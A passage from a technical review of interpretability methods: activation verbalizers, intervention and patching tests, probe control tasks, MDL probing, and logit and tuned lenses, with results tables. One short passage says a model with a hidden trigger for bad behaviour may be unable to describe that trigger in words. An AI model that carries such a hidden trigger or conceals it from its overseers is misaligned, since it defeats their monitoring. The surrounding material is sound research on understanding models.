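| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The first column gives the descriptions' similarity to the reference labels, as judged by a language model. The second measures how well a description predicts which words in a text match the activation's direction. Both have a maximum of 100.

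The table supports the claim that an explainer does best when its internal formats resemble the target's. This is narrower than Li, Guo and colleagues' conclusion that models have privileged access to their own internals. Llama 3 8B, a different model with activations very similar to the target's, did just as well as the target. The 70B model scored only 63.9 on SAE features until the researchers gave it a map they had already trained to convert the target's activations into its own format. They also find that similarity between activations predicts how well an explainer performs.

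The last row weakens the case for training. On whole activations, the untrained model beat every explainer from outside the 8B Llama family and came within seven points of the best. Its score is the best of five attempts with different input strengths, so it somewhat overstates the model's performance. Training on SAE features greatly improved descriptions of SAE features but helped much less with describing anything else.

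Explainers that start as copies of the target model learn faster than one that starts as a different model. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B, the copy, reached 71% of its final score on new features, while Qwen3 8B reached 35% of its own. The reference labels also contain mistakes, so the scores may understate the explainers' ability. For example, one feature that responds to phrases like "rather than" is labeled as technical terms about computation, but the trained explainer correctly described it as phrases that express a contrast.

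Another experiment tested how well explainers predict the result of an intervention. The researchers ran Qwen3 8B on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with ones from a similar sentence about Rome, and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. A trained copy of Qwen3 8B predicted the exact result 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama 3.1 8B and 5.0% for an untrained Qwen3 8B.

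However, the explainers could also read the sentence. A copy of Qwen3 8B trained without the inserted activation still scored 59.9%, higher than Llama's score with the activation. Most of the accuracy, and at least some of Qwen's advantage, must therefore come from predicting how Qwen behaves on a given text. In a third experiment, the explainers received no activations and had to predict whether Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint. Qwen3 8B again predicted its own behavior better than Llama did, by 83.4% to 58.1%.

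Later work suggests that an explainer doesn't always have to be built from the model it explains. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes SAE features from other models by using an adapter to convert the feature directions into the verbalizer's format. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains a verbalizer to favor accurate descriptions, and its Qwen3 4B version describes activations from larger models better than verbalizers built from those models do.

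### What a verbalizer could add

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a verbalizer could infer more than the activation holds and describe structure that isn't there. They accept that a probe or an SAE presumably has less capacity to do so, because it applies a simple operation to the activation. A verbalizer is also a black box, so nobody can trace a sentence in its description to a particular part of the activation.

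They have reasons to think the problem is manageable. The verbalizer receives one activation rather than the whole text, so they speculate that it has less to draw inferences from than a model that can reread the conversation. Also, an NLA isn't asked a question. If someone asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the question itself suggests an answer, and the oracle can build a plausible story around it. An NLA that mentions Russian does so without that hint.

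The opposite failure is also possible, where an activation holds information that a language model can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations.

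## The case for judging every method by intervention

Every explanation of a model's internals implies a prediction about how the model would behave if those internals were different. If a direction encodes that "keys" is plural, reversing it should change the model's verb from "are" to "is". Some researchers think this test matters more than whether an explainer's parameters came from the target model or from training. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) calls intervention a fundamental goal of interpretability and grades explainers by how well they can edit a model's behaviour.

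Intervention can test any explainer that points to a direction, such as a row of a lens, the weights of a probe or an entry in an SAE's dictionary. Supporters of trained explainers already rely on interventions, such as flipping the discs in Othello-GPT and changing the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse".

### Deleting a property

The most direct intervention deletes information and checks whether the model gets worse. If w is a linear probe's direction, scaled to length one, then

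h′ = h − (w · h) w

removes whatever the activation has along w. For w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), w · h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). The probe's reading of h′ is zero, as it would be for any other activation after this step.

A new probe might still find the property along another direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore repeat the deletion. They train a probe, delete what it found, train another on what is left, and continue until no linear probe does much better than guessing the most common label. They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts hidden words, and compared the damage with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. With nothing deleted, BERT got 57% to 58% of the words right.

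| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 84.4% | 31.8% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Type of named entity | 90.7% | 86.1% | 48.4% | 56.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 59.3% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 58.5% | 56.2% | 57.3% |
| Grammatical role (41 types) | 71.2% | 11.4% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

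A probe can find the start of a phrase about as accurately as a part of speech. But deleting information about phrase starts lowered BERT's accuracy by less than one percentage point, while deleting information about parts of speech lowered it by 24. Accuracy fell most on small grammatical words. On determiners such as "the", it fell from 82% to 17%, and BERT wrote "rotate" where it had written "and". In the last row, the procedure deleted so much of the activation that random deletion did equal damage, so that result isn't evidence either way.

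Deleting a direction may also remove information that merely correlates with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output step. For parts of speech, accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that the deletion had removed little else that BERT needed.

### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Deleting a direction can show that it matters, but not what its values mean. To learn what they mean, researchers copy part of an activation from one run into another, a method called activation patching or an interchange intervention. If a model reading "The Colosseum is in" answers "Paris" after part of its activation is replaced with the same part from "The Eiffel Tower is in", that part probably helps the model recall where landmarks are.

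The test is stricter when a researcher proposes a whole algorithm. Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks the left pair, then the right pair, and then compares the two results.

| Run | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input: A, A, B, C | Yes | No | No |
| Source input: D, E, F, F | No | Yes | No |
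| Base input with the source's left result | No | No | Yes |

Both inputs give "no", yet the algorithm predicts that the swap will produce "yes". The network can't pass by copying the source's answer.

Now suppose the network stores the two results in an activation with two numbers. The left result lies along v = (0.6, 0.8) and the right result along (−0.8, 0.6), with +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. The base activation is then (1.4, 0.2) and the source activation is (−1.4, −0.2). The swap is

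new h = base h + (v · source h − v · base h) v

Here v · h is 1 for the base and −1 for the source, so the swap subtracts 2v and gives (0.2, −1.4). Both results are now −1, and if the later layers compare their signs, the network outputs "yes". Replacing only the first or second number in the activation, instead of swapping along v, would leave one result positive and the other negative, so the output would stay "no".

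Distributed alignment search finds that direction by training. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as activation patching in a transformed basis. The network stays frozen while gradient descent adjusts a rotation of its activations:

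loss = −log p(the algorithm's answer | the network after the swap)

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps on which the network gives the algorithm's answer. In the original method, the number of dimensions to swap must be set in advance, but a version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns that number too.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score means every swap has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. But more than one algorithm can fit the same network. The paper that introduced the search found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word entails another, then showed that the same representation could be split into parts that identified the individual words.

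### Lenses, SAEs and probes on one scale

Bhalla and colleagues used interventions to compare different kinds of explainers. For the logit lens, the tuned lens and SAEs, they convert an activation into the explainer's own features, raise one feature above all the others, and convert the result back. They use the SAE's own decoder for the last step, and an approximate inverse for the lenses. For probes, they add the probe's direction to the activation.

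The researchers tested GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on 210 open-ended prompts such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". Each intervention tried to make the model write about one of ten topics, including coffee, chess, yoga and San Francisco, and succeeded if the topic's word appeared in the text. They also measured how far each intervention moved the activation, and had another language model grade the text for coherence.

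The two lenses generally succeeded most often for an edit of a given size. They worked about 50% to 60% of the time when the text stayed nearly as coherent as unedited text. One trained method, a dictionary trained with labels and for use in steering, did better on Gemma. Asking for the topic in the prompt produced more coherent text than any of the explainers.

Bhalla and colleagues blame the SAEs' results on bad labels. A feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes turned out to represent beans, so strengthening it only sometimes produced mentions of coffee. They suspect that the probes learned accidental patterns in their training sentences. Every probe had scored 100% on held-out examples, so ordinary accuracy tests didn't reveal any problem.

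The test also suits the lenses unusually well. A logit lens edit for "coffee" directly targets the final score for "coffee", and an edit succeeded if the word appeared. The researchers couldn't test the lens on "write in French" because it had no single token for that. No method was reliable across models on religious and gendered language. The directions of successful SAE edits were also nearly perpendicular to those of successful lens edits. An intervention can therefore show that a direction has the predicted effect without showing that the model normally uses that direction.

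These results date from 2024. *AxBench* (2025) also ranked SAEs below simple baselines, but a later result is more favourable. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) relabelled SAE features by matching them with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On Gemma 2 9B, the relabelled features steered about as well as LoRA fine-tuning for several of the sites, though less well than prompting.

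This supports the explanation that bad labels were limiting SAEs' performance, but labels weren't the only difference. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags and tuned the steering strength for each one, whereas AxBench used one strength for all features. The features they selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their old labels.

Newer evidence also counts against using probes to predict interventions. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, deleted single SAE features and looked at the cases where the output changed. Linear probes predicted the direction of the change correctly only 17% to 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. Predictions from the target model's own gradient were right 91% to 97% of the time, even though the features themselves came from training.

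### Swaps that open a dormant route

A swap can succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden numbers:

hidden = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The first number has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, although changing it would change the output. The third carries the signal. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, a successful swap should produce 5.

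| What the researcher swaps | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The diagonal between the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Swapping along the diagonal produces exactly the right output, even though the signal normally reaches the output only through the third number. The first number differs between the two inputs, and the swap turns part of that difference into a change in the second number. A search that scores directions only by whether the output is right will therefore rate the diagonal as highly as the third number.

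Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. When a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model adds "Mary". Earlier research had found that one of the model's feed-forward layers contributes little to this choice, and swapping that layer's entire activation didn't weaken the preference for "Mary". Yet alignment search found a single direction in the layer, and swapping only that direction reduced the preference by 47%.

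At least three quarters of the dimensions in that activation have no effect on the layer's output, because the output matrix maps them to zero. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%. A similar correction to a direction in the residual stream reduced its effect only from 141% to 128%, so that direction appears to be genuine. An effect above 100% means that the model now gives "John" the higher score on average.

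Wu, Geiger and colleagues published a reply in 2024. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the counterarguments to recent criticism of these methods. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the tiny network are artificial, because rotating its three hidden numbers can make the diagonal look like the real route and the third number look like a mixture. They think the distinction is firmer in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

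### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Alignment search normally allows only rotations, which are linear, so it can miss variables that a model may store nonlinearly. More flexible maps could capture these variables, but Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on flexibility, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

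Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input, look up the values the algorithm would compute, and make each swap produce an activation that gives the required answer. The map then computes the algorithm's values, and the network only has to provide distinct activations.

The experiments suggest that an interchange test can succeed even when the network can't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy was perfect for models with random weights and high for fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. With linear maps, accuracy was much closer to the largest model's own performance, but it was sometimes higher, so the linear maps may also have learned part of the task.

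The flexible maps passed tests on new sentences, which would normally count as good evidence. They failed when the test used names that hadn't appeared in training. A researcher who splits the examples at random into training and test sets could therefore miss the problem.

### Deletions that leave the information in place

Many researchers delete only one probe direction and treat the change in accuracy as a measure of how much the model needs the property. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example of how this can fail. Suppose the activation stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. If the later layers read the first copy, the model fails even though the activation still contains y, but if they read the second, accuracy stays the same even though the model depends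 on y.

Jiang trained small transformers and other sequence models on three tasks, including tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of ones. After one direction was deleted, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. A large drop in the model's accuracy can still show that later layers read that direction, but not that the model needs the property to be available at that layer.

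Repeating the deletion, as Elazar and colleagues do, changed the conclusion. On two of the tasks, deleting one direction had reduced the models' accuracy above chance by at most 5%. Repeated deletion reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. However, the procedure often reached its limit of 100 directions before the probes' accuracy fell to chance, and it removes only what a linear probe can detect.

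### Why interventions need limits too

A trained intervention can learn the task itself, just as a trained probe can. Alignment search is most at risk of this because it optimises for the same behaviour that the researcher later counts as evidence. A probe is trained without using the model's behaviour after an edit, so a successful edit along its direction is a more independent test. With the logit lens, the researcher can tune only the strength of the edit.

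The source of the parameters therefore still matters when we judge methods by intervention. Sutter and colleagues advise restricting the map to linear functions when there is reason to think the model stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. Running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights and testing the map on unfamiliar names would at least expose the failures they found. Hewitt and Liang's control for probes measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, and Sutter and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues (2024) have applied it to interventions.

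## Can a probe learn the task it is meant to detect?

Networks with random weights can pass interchange tests, and researchers had found years earlier that probes also scored surprisingly well on such networks. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) studied LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running vector. They trained a probe with 1,000 hidden units to name each word's part of speech from that vector, then repeated the training with fewer labelled sentences.

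| What the prediction uses | All labels | 10% of labels | 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector from the best trained language model | 97.0% | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| Vector from an untrained network | 93.8% | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| The word's most common tag | 89.9% | 88.6% | 81.8% |

When the probe is trained on all the labels, it scores only about three points lower on the untrained network than on the trained one. The untrained network can't have learned anything about grammar, so the probe must be learning most of the task itself.

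Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that random weights mix the current word with its neighbours but leave them all identifiable. With enough labelled examples, the probe can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To check this, they trained classifiers to name a nearby word from the vector, and the classifiers did better on vectors from untrained networks than on those from any trained network. The trained networks' lead on parts of speech therefore can't come from preserving the words' identities better.

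Cutting the labels to 1% exposes the problem, but 1% is an arbitrary choice, and the gap between the networks depends heavily on it.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang measure memorisation directly by giving the probe a second task that has nothing to do with language. They assign each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence:

| Sentence | Word | Real tag | Control tag |
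|---|---|---|---|
| The run was long | run | noun | adverb |
| They run daily | run | verb | adverb |
| The dog slept | dog | noun | verb |
| A dog barked | dog | noun | verb |

Nothing about "dog" makes it a verb in the control task, so the probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. If a word never appeared in training, the probe can get its tag right only by chance. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that gets 970 of 1,000 words right on the real task and 710 on the control task has a selectivity of 26 percentage points.

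Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers, using 45 part-of-speech tags. They compared ELMo with an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input.

| Representation | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Probe with a hidden layer: accuracy | Probe with a hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
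| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe and the probe with a hidden layer are almost equally accurate on real tags. But the probe with a hidden layer gets 92.8% of the random tags right, compared with 71.2% for the linear probe, so its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe, with about 46,000 weights, can memorise a lot.

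Selectivity also changes the comparison between networks. Probes on ELMo's second layer are no more accurate than probes on an untrained network, but they are much worse at memorising, so they probably rely less on word identity and more on something ELMo has learned.

Shrinking the probe to 10 hidden units raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6, and accuracy was still 97.2%. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by switching off random units during training, slightly reduced selectivity.

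The less selective probe also often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that this probe detected a proper noun and a sign of plurality separately and combined them itself. The linear probe made this mistake less often.

The most selective probe isn't always the most useful one. When the task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% and a simpler one scored 89.0%. But the more accurate probe had a selectivity of −0.7, because it did even better on the random version of the task. A researcher can't tell from selectivity how much accuracy to give up for a simpler probe.

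### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that charges the probe for the effort it takes to learn. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. If they share a probe that gives the right label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and 1 bit when p is 0.5. The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the full cost is

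codelength = bits for the labels, given the probe + bits for the probe

A probe that memorises arbitrary labels can make the first term small, but it needs many precise weights, which make the second term large.

A probe's complexity can be measured in two ways. The variational code counts the bits needed to describe the weights. It uses fewer bits for weights that don't need to be precise, and removes units the probe can do without. The online code sends labels but never the weights. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and both sides train the same probe on them. The sender uses that probe to encode the next batch, and both sides retrain on everything sent so far. They repeat this, roughly doubling the data each time. If a probe learns from few examples, most of the labels take few bits to send. The online code therefore does systematically what Zhang and Bowman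 did by cutting the labels to 10% and 1%.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo, using Hewitt and Liang's tasks and a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 is ELMo's word vectors before any context is added. Codelengths are in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Variational code: real | Variational code: control | Online code: real | Online code: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
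| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

Without a probe, each of the 950,000 training labels would take log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits to encode. The total would be 5.2 million bits, around 60 times as long as the shortest code in the table.

On layer 1, the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode as the real ones, although the accuracies are less than six points apart. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, because a word's random tag depends only on the word, while its real tag can also depend on the sentence. The random tags still need a much longer code, because the probe has to learn them word by word.

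The variational code also shows how large a probe each task needs. The probe started with 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers. On the model's layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to look for a suitable size by hand.

Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. On layer 0, accuracy ranked the real and random tasks in the wrong order in 8 of 10 probe settings, while codelength ranked them correctly in all 10. All the probes were networks with one or two hidden layers, so the result may not extend to very different kinds of probe.

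Codelength also separates trained networks from untrained ones, but the gap can be modest. In a second set of experiments, encoding part-of-speech labels took 483 kilobits with ELMo's word vectors alone, 273 with an untrained layer on top and 209 with ELMo's trained first layer. The untrained layer achieved about three quarters of the trained layer's saving, presumably because even a random mixture of neighbouring words gives the probe some context. The trained network had the shorter codelength in 27 of 28 comparisons across seven tasks, both layers and both codes.

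### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, think it is a mistake to prefer weak probes. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the label T before seeing the representation R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the English data, a word's part of speech has 3.61 bits of uncertainty. The best probe on BERT reduced this to 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations carry at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. A better probe might reduce the uncertainty further, but no probe can extract more information than the activations contain. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate of that information, whatever the probe's size.

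They then make a more damaging argument from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about something else. BERT's activations R are a function of the sentence S, so I(T; R) can't exceed I(T; S). Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle someone could recover the sentence from R, which makes the two quantities equal. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original text, and probing them for it can only teach us about language.

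The same argument applies to an untrained network that gives every sentence a different activation, and it would explain Zhang and Bowman's result.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, since learning words is a large part of knowing a language. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained parameters, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at a simple task. They also interpret the mistake with "Systems" differently, arguing that the more flexible probe misrepresents ELMo less often because it was more accurate overall.

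Their own experiments show that this definition leaves out whether a probe can find the information with the training data it has. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech. But their probes extracted more from BERT in only 5 of 11 languages, and in Turkish they extracted 0.13 bits less. Since BERT's activations can't contain less, the probe must have missed some of the information.

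Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may make grammatical information easier to extract, and recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously. The natural reply to their objection is that probes measure this ease, as with Alain and Bengio's image classifier, rather than the amount of information. Codelength is one way to quantify ease of extraction.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, make the distinction precise by splitting a probe's loss into parts:

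loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

The KL divergence is the number of extra bits the probe needs because its predictions are worse than the best possible ones. A low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well. Pimentel and colleagues had called this distinction false.

Suppose a perfect probe would have a loss of 0.1 bits on each of two layers, and the actual probe's loss is 0.2 bits on one and 0.5 on the other. The layers contain the same amount of information, but the actual probe's loss is 0.1 bits above the minimum on the first and 0.4 above it on the second. This excess is the KL term. If Pimentel and colleagues are right that all contextual layers contain equal information, any difference in loss between them must come from the KL term, so it measures how easily this kind of probe can extract the information from each layer with this much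 training data.

Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that selectivity is nearly equivalent to the control Pimentel and colleagues propose, which replaces the representation with a simpler one instead of replacing the labels. Their experiments support this less well than they suggest. Across more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16. They call this high agreement because the correlation between the accuracy and loss versions of either criterion was about as low. A researcher could easily choose different probes under the two criteria.

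Their derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation, but in Hewitt and Liang's control task, each label depends on the word, and the representation usually reveals the word.

### Control accuracy depends on the representation too

Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this assumption with GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). They used ordinary probes and also had GPT-2 do the labelling itself. For the second method, they gave GPT-2 a trained prefix of 200 artificial tokens, then a sentence, then the word to be labelled, and read the label from its next-token prediction. They repeated both methods on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

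| Method | Trained GPT-2: real tags | Trained GPT-2: random tags | Random GPT-2: real tags | Random GPT-2: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Most common tag | 12.6% | 6.6% | 12.6% | 6.6% |

The two standard checks give conflicting results for prompting. Its selectivity on the trained model is 19.8, the lowest of the three methods, which suggests that prompting learns the task on its own. But on the random model it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns very little on its own.

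Every method was less accurate on the control task's random tags when GPT-2's weights were random than when they were trained. If this accuracy depended only on the probe, it should be about the same on both models. Training evidently makes it easier to tell words apart from GPT-2's representations, so selectivity measures the representation as well as the probe.

The effect was reversed on ELMo, where the probe with a hidden layer scored 95.5% on random tags with the untrained network and 92.8% with the first trained layer. One possible reason is that the untrained network still received ELMo's trained word vectors, while the random GPT-2 kept nothing from training. The GPT-2 probes also trained for only one pass through the data.

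Untrained baselines vary just as much. A probe with a hidden layer scored 93.8% on Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM but 47.9% on the random GPT-2. Reporting only that a trained network beats an untrained one shows rather little if word identities were hard to recover from the untrained one.

Selectivity is easier to interpret when comparing two probes that read the same activations and train in the same way. Researchers often report it as a routine check without such a comparison. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) trained a nonlinear probe on RoBERTa that reached 96% accuracy on real tags and 63% on random ones. They cite the selectivity of 33 points as evidence that their probe isn't too flexible. However, they stopped training on the random tags after the same number of steps as on the real ones. Random tags may take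 longer to learn, so this could have made the probe look more selective.

### Controls for position in a chain of thought

Probes can take shortcuts other than memorising words, and newer studies design controls for the shortcuts their data make likely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, November 2026) applies linear probes to the activations of models that write out their reasoning before answering.

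They first run Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B on a question and save the activation at each token of the reasoning. They then run the model again with an instruction to answer immediately, and replace its last activation with a saved one. If the model now answers correctly, they label the saved activation "recovering", and otherwise "failed". The probe has to predict this label from the activation alone, on questions it hasn't trained on.

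A probe's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a random recovering activation above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over 25 tasks, the probes' AUROC is 0.84 on Llama and 0.80 on Qwen.

The likely shortcut is an activation's position in the text. Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by estimating how early each activation occurs. Mehrafarin and Konstas use two control tasks to check for this.

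Suppose that three of four questions have recovering activations at token 10, but only one does at token 200. The origin control gives all activations at a position the same random label, so all four at token 10 might become "failed". A probe can learn these labels only by identifying positions. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the questions at each position. Token 10 still has three "recovering" labels and token 200 still has one, but they now belong to random questions, so the best a probe can do is predict the success rate at each position.

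| Average over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC on the origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity against the origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| AUROC on the within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against the within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The probes detect position to some extent, since both controls score above 0.5. But position explains only a small part of their success. Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for all 25 tasks on both models.

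Some results are weaker than the averages suggest. On Causal Judgement, a set of questions about what caused an event, the Qwen probe scores 0.524, with selectivities of −0.021 and 0.042, so it detects almost nothing. On StrategyQA, which has far more questions, the same model's selectivities are only 0.086 and 0.138.

The within-position control also does not rule out a probe that only recognises easy questions. Shuffling labels among questions breaks any link between the label and the question, so such a probe would still do better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Comparing recovering and failed activations from the same question would be a stricter test.

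Transfer to other tasks gives some independent support. Probes trained on one task scored above chance on another in 587 of 600 pairings for each model, averaging 0.66 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen. The within-position control probes scored only 0.52 and 0.51 on other tasks. A probe that had merely memorised details of its own task shouldn't transfer, although one that had learned a general sign of an easy question might.

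### Shortcuts that random labels don't catch

A control task rules out only the shortcut it tests for. Random tags measure how well a probe can memorise arbitrary facts about words, but a probe can also learn a simple rule, such as converting Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" into "black" and "white". That rule takes few parameters, so a small probe might learn it even if it memorises poorly. The probe's selectivity would then be high, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model represents the discs by colour.

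Codelength has the same weakness, since a simple rule takes few bits to encode. An untrained network is a better check in this case. If the same probe fails on it, training must have made the property easier to extract, though perhaps only by providing the features the rule uses. Trying other labels, as Nanda and colleagues did, is better still.

A failed probe isn't conclusive either. On Causal Judgement, where the Qwen probe was close to chance, Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question from its own recovering and failed activations. Pointing the model's last activation along that direction raised accuracy from 56% to 86%. This shows that recovering and failed activations can differ in a way that affects the output even when one linear probe can't separate them across questions. It doesn't show that the model already encoded the correct answers, because building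 the directions required those answers.

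## What trained and untrained lenses show and miss

The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses offer the closest comparison between trained and untrained explainers. All three apply the target model's own normalisation and unembedding to an activation, but they handle the activation differently before that. The logit lens leaves it unchanged, the Jacobian lens multiplies it by the model's average derivative, and the tuned lens multiplies it by a trained matrix and adds a trained constant. When two of these lenses give different outputs for the same activation, the difference must come from that first step.

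### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues define the tuned lens for a given layer as

tuned lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(A h + b))

where the matrix A and the vector b are the trained parameters. The loss is the KL divergence between the model's final probabilities and the lens's. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.8 and "is" 0.2, while the lens gives each 0.5. The loss is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. No human labels are involved, because the model's own output is the target.

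Training starts with A as the identity, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens and departs from it only where that lowers the loss. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of lenses for a model takes less than an hour on eight A40 graphics processors.

The logit lens fails on several models, so Belrose and colleagues wanted a replacement. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token is often the input token. The lens also favours some words regardless of the text. To measure this, they averaged the lens's probability for each vocabulary item over many texts and compared the result with the same average for the model's real output. For most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

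The tuned lens has much less of this bias than the logit lens and predicts the next token better on every model tested. A lens trained on a base model also works well on fine-tuned versions of it. The trained matrices may be larger than they need to be. Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni (2026) replaced them with corrections that act on only a few directions. This cut the parameters by over 95%, and the lens still closely matched the final output on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

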